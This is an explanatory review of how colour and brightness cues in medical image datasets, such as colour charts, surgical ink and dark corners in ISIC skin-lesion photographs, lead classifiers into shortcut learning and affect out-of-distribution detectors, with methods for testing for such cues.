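# Colour cues in medical image datasets and their effect on classifiers and anomaly detectors

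## Colour cues, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Medical images often contain colours unrelated to the patient's disease. Some photographs of skin lesions, for example, include a colour chart, an oval coloured patch used to calibrate the picture's colours. A dermatologist looking for cancer ignores the chart, but a computer program trained on such pictures may use it to make a diagnosis. In one widely used training set, charts appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found that a standard classifier trained on this set relied partly on the chart when it predicted "benign". When they inserted charts into photographs of malignant lesions, the classifier misdiagnosed significantly more of them.

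The photographs came from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). ISIC describes the archive as the largest public collection of quality-controlled dermoscopic images, which are pictures of skin taken with a technique that removes surface reflection. Kurtansky, in *From Principles to Practice*, counts 549,575 public images in 53 datasets, and they come from many clinics and devices.

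### How a classifier comes to rely on colour

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable weights. It takes the pixel values of an image as input (in a colour photograph, three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue) and outputs a probability for each class, such as benign or malignant. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the correct labels of thousands of pictures and gradually changes the weights to reduce the error. Because the error depends only on the labels and the predictions, training will strengthen a response to a chart if that reduces the error, just as it would strengthen a response to an irregular border.

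Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could therefore solve the task equally well by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. A person would choose shape, but the network learned position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing once the experimenters broke the link between position and class. Nothing in the training pictures could have shown that shape was the intended rule. The usual check, testing on a random share of the same pictures held back from training, would not have exposed the problem either, because those pictures have their stars and moons in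 the same corners.

The literature has many names for this. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour. Four terms need fixed meanings here:

- A *spurious cue* is an image feature that goes with a label in one dataset but does not indicate the disease.
- A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model has learned and that relies on a spurious cue.
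- An *artefact* is anything visible in a medical image that is not the patient's anatomy or disease, such as ink, a ruler or a chart.
- The *region of interest* (ROI) is the part of the image that should decide the diagnosis, such as the lesion or the heart.

Finding a cue in a dataset does not prove that a classifier trained on it has learned the shortcut, because a shortcut is a property of the model rather than the data. Artefacts and spurious cues overlap only partly. A ruler that appears equally often beside every diagnosis is an artefact but not a cue, while the colour of healthy skin around a lesion can be a cue but is not an artefact, because it is part of the patient.

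*Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) traces the link between diagnoses and artefacts such as charts and pen marks to hospitals. The patient's condition determines both the visible signs of disease and the label, while the hospital's way of taking pictures determines the artefacts. The choice of hospitals that contribute to the dataset then links artefacts to labels, because hospitals contribute different kinds of patient. ISIC lists one collection, "Moles in children", with 9,251 images, all of benign lesions. Any habit peculiar to its photographers, such as using a particular lamp, would be associated with the label "benign".

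Medical routine can produce the same effect inside a single hospital. Doctors who suspect cancer often place a ruler next to the lesion to record its size. In a rough count, *Interpretations are useful* (2019) found a ruler or other measure in 13% of cancerous and 5% of benign ISIC images. A ruler therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by about 2.6. This is far weaker evidence than the chart provides for a benign lesion, but the networks in that experiment still learned to use it.

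Results from the 2019 ISIC challenge, a public competition for skin-lesion classifiers, suggest that such rules can cause classifiers to miss melanomas. Bissoto reports that average recall, the share of melanomas the classifiers recognised, was 0.7 for melanoma overall but 0.53 for melanomas with pen markings. In the training images, pen markings were more common beside two other conditions, actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma, so a classifier that had linked ink to those labels would miss more of the marked melanomas. The marked melanomas may have been harder to classify for other reasons, though, so establishing the cause would require comparing the same lesions with and without ink.

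### Three kinds of colour cue

Coloured objects are the easiest cues to see. Besides charts and surgical ink, they include the blue and orange band-aids or patches and purple skin marker that *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists as spurious ISIC features. Because these objects have outlines, investigators can count them, cut them out, recolour them or paste them into other pictures, which explains why so much of the experimental evidence concerns charts and ink.

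Other cues tint the whole image. A warm lamp or a camera's white balance (its setting for which colour counts as white) shifts every pixel of a photograph. Tissue slides also vary in overall colour. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, and the resulting colours depend on the laboratory's procedure and the scanner. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of 503 slide images in which staining protocols and imaging hardware vary along with the type of cancer and the species, since some of the tissue is canine. A tint across the whole image cannot be cut out, and because it also affects the diseased tissue, correcting it can alter colours needed for diagnosis.

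Background colour is the colour around the region of interest. In a skin photograph, it includes the surrounding skin, which may be pale, dark or inflamed, and the dark corners that some instruments leave. The *SemanticLens* list contains both red skin and dark corners. Geirhos and colleagues give an everyday equivalent, in which a network classifies cows well on grassland but fails when the cow is on a beach, because it learned to use grass to predict "cow".

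X-rays and most other scans have no colour, so brightness is the equivalent cue. CheXpert, the main chest X-ray collection in this field, contains 224,316 images of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) labelled the images for 14 findings with a program that reads the radiologists' written reports.

All three kinds of cue have greyscale counterparts. A metal marker on an X-ray is an object, a difference in exposure between two machines alters the whole image, and a black border is background. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise individual hospitals almost perfectly, for instance from a hospital-specific metal token on the scan. Combined with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, this let it predict the disease reasonably well while learning little about pneumonia itself, and it performed surprisingly badly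 on scans from new hospitals. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds chest drains, left–right markers and the make of MRI scanner to the documented cases, and warns that networks can also exploit cues too subtle for people to notice. Looking through the images is therefore necessary but may not reveal every cue.

### What an anomaly detector is for

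An anomaly detector scores how unusual an image is. Some detectors look for disease directly by learning what healthy scans look like and flagging scans that differ. Others screen images for a classifier, which always divides its probability among the classes it was trained on and can assign high confidence to an image unlike any in its training set. A detector that flags such an image can withhold the prediction and send the case to a doctor.

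Images are *in-distribution* if they resemble the training data and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they differ from it in class or appearance. An OOD detector flags OOD images so that a classifier does not treat them as ordinary inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats anomaly detection, novelty detection and OOD detection as related problems with a common goal, and many methods work for more than one of them.

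A new class, or semantic shift, means that the image shows something the classifier has no label for, such as a stroke in a brain scan when its only labels are "healthy" and "Alzheimer's disease". A changed appearance, or covariate shift, means that the labels still apply but the image looks different, for example because of a new scanner or a different stain. Formally, the distribution of images *p*(*x*) changes, while *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label *y* given the image *x*, stays the same.

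Researchers also grade OOD images by their distance from the training data. *Near-OOD* images resemble the training data and are usually hard to detect. *Far-OOD* images differ clearly in both content and style. One benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues uses a classifier that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients on one type of MRI scan. It treats scans of the same type from a scanner withheld from training as a change in appearance, brain scans with stroke damage as near-OOD, and scans of the heart or abdomen as far-OOD.

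The borders between these categories are partly a matter of convention. CT scans of the same Alzheimer's patients still carry valid labels, so strictly they would count as a change in appearance. Gutbrod and colleagues class them as near-OOD because a classifier trained on MRI could not be expected to classify them reliably. "Near-OOD performance" may therefore refer to different tasks in different papers.

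Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to a changed appearance, and the disagreement matters a good deal for colour. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), detectors meant to find new classes mostly respond to changes in appearance. This works on far-OOD images, where content and appearance change together, but when a familiar class has an unfamiliar look, the detector raises an alarm over an image that the classifier should have handled. Gutbrod and colleagues object that medical training sets are often small, that a classifier may not cope with a new scanner, and that detecting the new scanner can then be more useful than trying to make the classifier robust. Both positions seem right for different classifiers. An alarm over a yellowish lamp is useful only if the lamp makes the diagnosis less accurate, so accuracy on the altered images has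 to be measured before judging the alarm.

Three families of detector recur in the chapters that follow:

- *Confidence-based detectors* work mainly from the classifier's output or its last layers. The simplest takes the highest class probability as its score, so that 0.99 for "benign" counts as familiar and 0.55 as suspicious.
- *Feature-based detectors* use the hidden layers, which turn each image into a long list of numbers called features. The detector measures how far this list lies from the lists that the training images produced.
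- *Detectors trained only on normal images* need no diagnostic classifier. One common design learns to reconstruct normal images and scores a new image by the reconstruction error, on the assumption that it will reproduce unfamiliar content badly.

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors that work with an already trained classifier. They used tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans, and found that results from large benchmarks of natural images did not carry over to these medical images.

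### How AUROC measures a score

Most of the studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The positive cases are the unusual images for an OOD detector and the malignant lesions for a cancer classifier.

Suppose a detector gives two unusual images the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary images the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each unusual image with each ordinary one gives six pairs. The image with 0.9 outranks all three ordinary images, and the image with 0.4 outranks two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score unusual images lower than ordinary ones.

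The same arithmetic shows how much a spurious cue can raise a classifier's AUROC. A rule could ignore the lesion's pixels, mark a lesion as benign if a chart lies beside it, and give all other lesions the same higher score. In the data of Nauta and colleagues, 46% of benign images and no malignant ones contain a chart. A random malignant lesion would therefore outrank a random benign one 46% of the time and tie with it 54% of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73.

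AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine where a clinic should set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms that threshold would cause.

### A cue in the training data, or an artefact that is new

Colour can mislead an anomaly detector in two ways. In the first, a colour that was present during training makes a strange image look normal. For example, a classifier may have learned to associate colour charts with benign lesions. If it is then given a melanoma beside a chart, a combination that never occurred in training, the detector should raise a warning. But the chart pushes the classifier towards a confident "benign" prediction, and a confidence-based detector treats high confidence as a sign that the image is familiar. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that tested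 this mechanism with *counterfactual images*, which are copies of an image with only one thing changed. In that work, artefacts that produced high-confidence predictions made confidence-based detectors less effective.

In the other situation, the artefact is absent from the training data and appears only when the system is in use. The classifier cannot have learned a shortcut from it, but its colour still affects whether the detector finds it. Anthony and colleagues trained skin-lesion classifiers on images free of ink, rulers and charts, then tested 40 detectors on images that contained ink or charts. Most of the detectors were better at finding artefacts whose colour resembled that of the lesions. For example, they found red ink more easily than black ink. This is contrary to the usual expectation that the images most similar to the training data are the hardest to detect.

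The same ISIC chart was a training cue for the classifier of Nauta and colleagues and a new artefact for the classifiers of Anthony and colleagues, only because the training images were chosen differently. Deleting every picture with a chart before training prevents a classifier from learning the chart as a shortcut, but it also makes the chart an unfamiliar object that the detector must catch, whatever its colour.

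## Checking a skin-lesion dataset and its classifier for colour cues

A check for colour cues starts with the dataset, where it takes little more than counting, and then moves on to the trained classifier:

1. Count the images that contain the cue, separately for each diagnosis.
2. Calculate how well the cue predicts the diagnosis by itself.
3. Train a classifier on images in which the lesion is hidden, and measure what it can still predict.
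4. Remove the cue from test images that have it, add it to test images that lack it, and record how the classifier's predictions change.

Counts and tests with the lesion hidden can reveal colour cues in a dataset. Editing the test images shows whether a particular classifier relies on those cues. This method needs only the classifier's predicted probabilities, so it also works on a commercial product whose weights and training data are secret.

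Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2021 and used convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of those years. Some newer dermatology systems build on foundation models, much larger networks pretrained on broad collections of images. The percentages from the older experiments don't show how a foundation model behaves, but the same tests can be run on one.

### Counting the cue and scoring it alone

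Nauta and colleagues downloaded 21,804 images from the ISIC archive. Colour charts appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46.5%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. If the charts had been equally common in both groups, about 1,030 malignant images would have contained one, so chance cannot explain the gap.

The previous section worked out the AUROC of the charts alone, and the same calculation works for any cue. Let *p* be the share of benign images with the cue and *q* the share of malignant images with it, and let a simple rule rank every image with the cue as less suspicious than every image without it. For a random benign and a random malignant image, the rule gets the order right if only the benign one has the cue, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*). It produces a tie if both or neither have the cue. Counting ties as half gives

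AUROC = (1 + *p* − *q*) / 2.

For the charts this is (1 + 0.465 − 0) / 2, the same 0.73 as before. Rulers are more common beside cancers, so the two shares swap places in the formula. With the rough ISIC count of 13% and 5% from the previous section, the result is (1 + 0.13 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.54, barely better than chance. A spreadsheet of artefacts and diagnoses is therefore enough to rank the artefacts by how well each predicts the diagnosis. If it has columns for several artefacts, a simple statistical model fitted to those columns alone will show how well they predict it together.

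Deleting the charted images leaves 12,831 images and raises the malignant share from 11.5% to 19.5%. The accuracy of a classifier that labels every image benign would therefore fall from 88.5% to 80.5%, even though the classifier had not changed. This makes the difference in accuracy before and after the deletion a poor measure of how much a classifier relies on a shortcut.

Sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions that the classifier recognises) and specificity (the share of benign lesions that it correctly clears) do not depend on how many lesions of each kind the test set contains, but specificity does depend on which benign lesions are included. The classifier of Nauta and colleagues had a specificity of 0.750 on the full test set but only 0.537 on the images without charts, where it labelled nearly half of the benign lesions malignant. It cleared 99.9% of the benign lesions with a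 chart, which raised the overall figure. The problem would not have been visible in the precision, the share of "malignant" predictions that are correct. Precision is about 0.32 on both sets, because the charted images add almost no false alarms.

Counting by source also helps. *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021) traces the charts to SONIC, a dataset from a study of moles in children. A chart therefore indicates a young patient as well as a benign lesion. Erasing the chart leaves the child's skin and the effects of the camera and lighting in the image, and a classifier could use any of these as a cue instead.

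Dark corners are another unevenly distributed artefact. They appear when the round lens of the dermatoscope, the instrument for taking dermoscopic images, does not fill the rectangular frame. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) started from an ISIC selection with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, and found more dark corners among the melanomas. To build a test set of 2,062 dark-corner images per class, they had to add 1,493 non-melanoma images from outside the selection. The selection must therefore have contained about 569 non-melanoma images with dark corners, roughly one for every 3.6 melanomas with them.

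The most recent count, in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026), covers the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC challenge. It found dark corners or borders in 9,187 images (36%), ruler marks in 3,445 (14%), and black, purple, green, red or blue ink in 621 (2.5%). Annotators outlined ink and dark corners by hand, while a neural network drafted the outlines of hairs and rulers for people to correct. The survey has no category for colour charts. Its totals are not broken down by diagnosis, so they cannot be used to identify which artefacts are spurious cues. But each outline carries the file name of its image, so a user can match it to the public diagnosis and count the artefacts by diagnosis. The outlines also mark the pixels to erase in a later test.

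Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, compared artefacts with diagnoses. They recorded seven artefacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches on the skin. The correlations with malignancy were modest. This is compatible with the stark result for charts, because the two groups used different selections from the same archive. A count applies only to the files counted, so readers can't tell which cues were present from the statement "we trained on ISIC".

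The modest correlations were still a puzzle, because the same laboratory had already found that networks could predict the diagnosis without seeing the lesion.

### Training with the lesion hidden

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) ran that earlier experiment in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They removed the medical evidence from the same 2,594 ISIC images in stages. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible, since an irregular border is a sign of melanoma. Next they covered the outline with a black rectangle. The rectangle's size still revealed the lesion's size, so in the last version they enlarged any rectangle smaller than 250 × 250 pixels to that size, which covers about 70% of a 299 × 299 image.

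They trained a separate network on each version and tested it on images with the same kind of covering. This avoids a problem with classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, which may give unpredictable results on images with black rectangles because their training images had none.

In 2020 the group repeated the experiment, but also replaced everything outside the lesion with the corresponding pixels of an average training image, so that all images had the same background. The table gives the mean AUROC over ten runs on the ISIC images.

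| What the network saw | Original background | Averaged background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Rectangle of at least 250 × 250 pixels | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The network still reached an AUROC of 0.711 with most of the image covered. As a control, the researchers trained and tested a network on completely black images, and it scored 0.50, the level expected by chance. They also compared the 0.711 with an AUROC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists who had judged 100 uncovered ISIC images in another study. The network's higher score is striking, but the comparison is loose because the doctors saw different pictures and a different mix of lesions.

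The size and position of the lesion seem to account for a good part of the advantage over chance in the 0.711 score, and the surroundings for the rest. A very large lesion needed a rectangle of more than 250 × 250 pixels, and a lesion near the edge of the picture pushed part of its rectangle out of the frame. When every image had the same average background, the rectangle was almost the only thing that varied, and the network still scored 0.598. Bissoto and colleagues also found that networks trained with rectangles grouped lesions by size and position far more than networks trained on whole images did. Doctors do consider size, but these photographs had no standard magnification, so size in pixels is an unreliable substitute for size in millimetres.

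Some of the information in the surroundings may also be medically valid. Dermatologists consider a patient's age and sex, and skin can show both to some degree. The experiment therefore gives an upper limit on what spurious cues in the surroundings might contribute, but it doesn't identify them.

The patches cannot fully explain the result, because a network trained on ISIC images with the large rectangle scored 0.715 on the Atlas images, which contain no patches. A simple colour tint also seems unlikely to explain it, because the researchers randomly shifted the hue of every image by up to 20% during both training and testing. This would not have removed differences in brightness.

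Bissoto and colleagues suggest two explanations for how networks could do so well when each artefact was only weakly related to the diagnosis. The networks might combine many weak cues into a strong one, or they might rely mainly on slight differences in equipment or procedure that people do not notice. The researchers thought the second explanation more probable, though both could be true.

They also tested whether networks could detect the artefacts, training one network for each of the seven. With 90% of the image covered, these networks reached AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.98 on ISIC images, and patches were the easiest to detect. On the Atlas images, the ink detector fell to chance under the same covering, so some of what it had learned was specific to ISIC. The experiment shows that covering the lesion does not also hide the artefacts, although a network that can detect ink when trained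 to do so will not necessarily use it for a diagnosis.

Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, doubted the use of rectangles to hide lesions, since shape is crucial to the diagnosis, and used masks that keep the lesion's shape. These masks leave an outline that dermatologists use, so a good score is no longer evidence that the classifier relies on the background. The blacked-out lesions in the table have the same limitation. Comparing them with the rectangles shows roughly how much the outline contributes. On the original ISIC background it contributed almost nothing (0.773 against 0.771), perhaps because the tight rectangle still revealed the lesion's size.

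Two other results from 2019 are harder to dismiss. Bissoto and colleagues gave some networks only maps of the structures that dermatologists look for in a lesion, such as pigment networks and globules. These networks did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin. Hiding the lesion also hardly affected the results for lesions that the Atlas's editors had graded as difficult, so the networks were probably not using much of the lesion in those cases.

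### Making the cue point the wrong way

An ordinary test set may not reveal that a classifier depends on a weak cue. In *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues point out that making a classifier robust to artefacts hardly changes its scores when the artefacts correlate only mildly with the labels.

One solution is a *trap set*, which splits the data so that an artefact is strongly linked to one diagnosis in the training images and to the opposite diagnosis in the test images. For example, dark corners might appear mostly with malignant lesions in training and mostly with benign lesions in testing. A classifier that relies on the lesion itself should do equally well on both sets, while one that relies on the corners will fail on the test images.

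Bissoto and colleagues built such a set from their seven artefacts. Two standard networks did very well on the training and validation images but had AUROCs of only 0.526 and 0.447 on the trap test. The networks clearly learned to use the artefacts when these predicted the diagnosis well. But the researchers had deliberately strengthened that correlation, so the result does not show how much the networks would rely on the artefacts at their weaker, natural correlations. A trap set also requires retraining, so it can test a design and a training method but not a finished product.

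### Painting charts out and pasting them in

An assessor can test a finished classifier by changing only the cue in the test images. Nauta and colleagues did this with charts as the cue, using VGG16, an older convolutional network. They kept the network's pretrained feature layers fixed, trained the last layers on 80% of their ISIC images, and tested on the remaining 20%. They counted an image as malignant if the predicted probability of malignancy was at least 0.4, a low threshold chosen to catch more cancers.

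The researchers removed charts from benign images by inpainting, erasing each chart and using a second network to fill the gap with plausible pixels. This network had first been trained to fill holes in photographs of celebrities' faces. They trained it further on skin images without charts, cutting random ovals near the edges for it to fill, so that it would paint only skin. They took the chart outlines from earlier work but found that these sometimes missed the rim. A remaining strip of blue could have led the network to repaint the chart in its original colour, so they widened each outline slightly before erasing.

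For the opposite test, they cut charts out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded every image in which the chart overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

To measure the effect, they calculated the *mean absolute deviation* (MAD), the average change in the probability that the classifier gives to the correct diagnosis:

MAD = (1/*n*) Σ | *P*(*y* | *x*′) − *P*(*y* | *x*) |

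Here *x* is an original image, *x*′ is the edited copy, *y* is the true diagnosis, and the sum runs over all *n* images. Suppose that pasting in a chart lowers the predicted probability of malignancy from 0.90 to 0.45 in one melanoma, from 0.60 to 0.20 in another and from 0.50 to 0.35 in a third. The changes are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, so the MAD is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.4, the second and third melanomas are now misdiagnosed, but the first is still diagnosed correctly even though its probability changed most. The MAD should therefore be read with the share of diagnoses that flipped. It also ignores the direction of each change, so the researchers reported how many images had predictions that moved away from the correct diagnosis.

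| Edit to the test images | MAD | Moved away from the correct diagnosis | Diagnosis flipped | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart painted out of benign images | 0.268 | 99.7% | 21.1% | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Chart pasted into malignant images | 0.462 | 98.9% | 69.5% | 88.6% | 19.1% |

The 69.5% is a share of all 361 malignant lesions, since 88.6% minus 19.1% is 69.5%. The study's text mistakenly describes it as a share of the malignant lesions that the classifier initially recognised. About 78% of those flipped.

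Removing a chart reduced the classifier's accuracy much less than adding one. After inpainting, the classifier still labelled 78.8% of the formerly charted lesions as benign, compared with only 53.7% of the benign lesions that never had a chart. It must therefore have been using other information as well. Nauta and colleagues suspect that charts happen to accompany easier lesions. That may be true, but the charts come from a study of children, so the classifier may also have recognised young skin or some habit of the SONIC photographers, neither of which inpainting would have removed.

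Tests on edited images can mislead if the classifier reacts to traces of the editing. To check for this, the researchers inpainted random ovals in test images that had no chart. The edited images had a median similarity to the originals of 0.978, on an index where 1 means identical. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870, and specificity rose from 0.537 to 0.559. Most predictions hardly changed, and those that did tended to move towards "benign". Removing charts pushed predictions for almost every image towards "malignant", so traces of the inpainting cannot explain that shift.

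A few predictions did change sharply in this check. In many of these images, the inpainting had covered part of the lesion. In a small number, it had erased a ruler, and the classifier's malignancy score fell. Rulers may therefore be a second shortcut, though the check was not designed to test this.

A pasted chart might lower the predicted probability of cancer simply by covering informative skin. To test this, the researchers inpainted the same area in the malignant images instead of placing a chart there. The large drops in probability disappeared, which means the chart itself caused them.

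However, a chart can disturb a classifier without being a learned shortcut. The researchers also trained a classifier on images from which they had painted out all the charts. It could not have learned to link charts with benign lesions, yet pasted charts still flipped 33.5% of its malignant diagnoses. The researchers suggest that the charts were too unfamiliar for it to handle. The 69.5% therefore probably reflects both a learned shortcut and a reaction to an unfamiliar object, so a test of this kind should include a comparison classifier trained without the cue. The removal test is less affected by this problem, since painting out charts flipped only 0.6% of the comparison classifier's benign diagnoses.

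### Inking real lesions

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas). They then marked the skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink, rather than adding marks digitally, and photographed the lesions again. They also cropped the marked pictures by hand to remove the ink. The classifier was a convolutional network approved as a medical device in Europe, which its developers had trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

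| Version of the image | Sensitivity | Specificity | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the melanoma scores and more than tripled the number of false alarms, but the AUROC fell by only 0.047. Because the scores of both moles and melanomas rose, their ranking changed much less than the number of moles above the fixed threshold. An assessor who looked only at the AUROC would have missed the 41 additional patients who might have been sent for further examination.

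The apparent improvement in sensitivity with ink is a difference of one melanoma. With only 23 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the unmarked images is 79% to 99.2%, so the study provides much stronger evidence about false alarms than about missed cancers.

The classifier performed better on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones, even though neither contained ink. Something else in the margins may have misled it, or it may have worked better when the lesion filled more of the frame. An assessor could separate the two by cropping the unmarked images in the same way, which would change the framing without adding or removing ink.

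Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings were especially common beside melanomas in the training images, which would explain why the classifier associated ink with cancer. In the 2019 ISIC challenge, by contrast, pen marks were associated with missed melanomas. The same violet line could therefore cause a false alarm in one product and a missed melanoma in another, so testing one classifier does not show which way another will err.

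### Testing a cue that cannot be edited

Some features, such as the patient's age or the asymmetry of a lesion, are hard to paint in or out. Reimers and colleagues tested these without changing any images. Their method tests whether the classifier's prediction, *Ŷ*, is still statistically dependent on a feature, *X*, among images that share the same true diagnosis, *Y*.

The comparison must hold the diagnosis fixed because all lesions with a chart are benign. Any accurate classifier will give them low melanoma scores on average, even if it never uses the chart. But if benign lesions with a large chart receive different scores from benign lesions with a small chart or none, the classifier's accuracy cannot explain the difference.

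The simplest of their three statistical tests subtracts the average for each diagnosis from both the feature and the prediction, then measures the correlation between the remainders. The researchers shuffled the values a thousand times to see how large a correlation arises by chance, and accepted the real correlation if it exceeded 99% of the shuffled ones. The other two tests can also detect nonlinear relationships. If at least two of the three tests found a dependence, the researchers counted the feature as used by the classifier.

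They applied this to 23 outputs of classifiers that followed two successful designs from 2018 and 2019. Nine outputs predicted melanoma and six predicted seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The other eight came from a single group of networks that distinguished eight diagnoses, so the outputs do not represent 23 independent classifiers.

Charts influenced 22 of the 23 outputs, while the lesion's colours influenced only six. Dermatologists count how many of six colours (white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black) appear in a lesion, because melanomas tend to contain more of them. The lesion's asymmetry and border, which dermatologists also use, did influence all nine melanoma outputs of the 2018 design. Reimers and colleagues also found that age influenced 20 outputs and skin colour influenced many.

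To see whether the method gives false positives, they tested it on four features that should be nearly useless, including the lesion's angle in the picture and the handwritten digit its outline most resembled. The majority vote found a dependence in only two of 92 combinations of feature and output, both involving the image's number in the ISIC archive. Images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so even these two results may reflect a real difference between sources.

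The contrast between charts and lesion colour should be interpreted cautiously, because the program counted a colour as present if a single pixel fell within the specified range, which is much cruder than a doctor's judgement. A classifier might use the amount or arrangement of brown without using the number of colours counted this way. Reimers and colleagues speculate that neural networks rely more on shape than colour, which would fit their results for asymmetry and border.

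If that is right, the charts may not work as a *colour* cue at all. The researchers measured the area of the charts and not their colour, and Nauta and colleagues added or removed whole charts. A classifier could respond to a large oval at the edge of the picture whatever its colour. Bissoto and colleagues found that their network trained on whole images grouped pictures by oval outlines, whether these came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or large lesions. But in a network that saw only the surroundings of the lesion, the charts in similar images had similar colours. A direct test would change only the chart's colour, for example by comparing blue, orange and grey versions with the same outline and position. If the grey chart changes as many diagnoses as the blue one, correcting the dataset's colours will not help.

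A dependence test also gives weaker evidence of cause than editing an image does, because chart area may be correlated with other features of the SONIC photographs that the classifier is reacting to. More than 9,000 of the 10,000 images in the chart test came from SONIC, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The dependence test complements editing because it can examine features that have no outline, whereas editing isolates cues that someone can cut out.

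### What heatmaps can and cannot show

Many researchers look for shortcuts with heatmaps, also called saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its estimated importance for the classifier's prediction. A common method, Grad-CAM, calculates this importance from the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. If the bright area lies on a chart, the classifier may be using the chart as a shortcut.

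Heatmaps are useful for finding artefacts that may influence a classifier. In Winkler and colleagues' study, heatmaps highlighted the ink in connection with false alarms, which agreed with the results from their photographs of marked and unmarked skin. Pewton and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which heatmaps of many different networks frequently highlighted hair, air pockets, gel and rulers. An assessor who has no list of artefacts could start with a few hundred heatmaps and count the features that are repeatedly highlighted.

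The bright area of a heatmap does not show how much the diagnosis depends on that area. Pewton and colleagues report that when two of them earlier removed dark corners from ISIC images, the heatmaps moved strongly towards the lesions while accuracy stayed about the same. Someone judging by the heatmaps would have concluded that the classifier had improved considerably. Instead of judging heatmaps by eye, the 2023 study calculated the average brightness and contrast of each one inside and outside the dark corners. This makes the comparison more objective, but it still does not measure the corners' effect on the diagnosis.

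A heatmap also explains only one prediction, and Reimers and colleagues cite several studies that found such maps fragile or insensitive to changes in the network's weights. Their main objection is that many features have no location. Of the twelve features they tested, only the chart occupies a definite region of the image, unlike age, asymmetry, skin colour or a yellowish tint from a lamp. A heatmap of a tinted photograph may well highlight the lesion, because the tint is there too, and falsely suggest that the classifier is using medical evidence.

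Bissoto and colleagues tried two heatmap methods on their networks and gave up on both, because one did not work with their complex architecture and the other, Grad-CAM, produced maps that were too coarse. They also had doubts about methods that blur or cover parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes. Blurring may have no effect, and a block of solid colour can distort the predictions of a network that was not trained on such blocks. Nauta and colleagues addressed this second problem by filling the gap with skin. For a suspected tint, the equivalent would be to shift the colour balance of the test images by an amount that occurs between real cameras, then calculate the MAD and the share of flipped diagnoses, as for the charts. However, the shift also changes the colour of the lesion, so a large effect could mean that the classifier relies on either the lighting or the lesion's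 own colours.

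## Brightness, stain and overlays in X-rays, tissue slides and ultrasound

When the colour cue is a separate object, such as a colour chart beside a mole, an investigator can outline, count and erase it. In other medical images, the cue is often a property of the whole image, such as its contrast or stain, or it overlaps the anatomy. The same checks apply, but the investigator may have to count hospitals and machines instead of objects, and edit the whole image instead of one corner.

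### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Two hospitals can X-ray the same chest and produce visibly different images. Contrast and sharpness depend on the machine's age and make, the manufacturer's image processing and the technologist's settings. The technologist also places a small metal marker, usually an L or R, to show the patient's left or right side, and its style varies between hospitals. The brightness of the borders depends partly on how the patient stands. These differences become cues to disease when the hospitals contribute different proportions of sick and healthy patients to a dataset.

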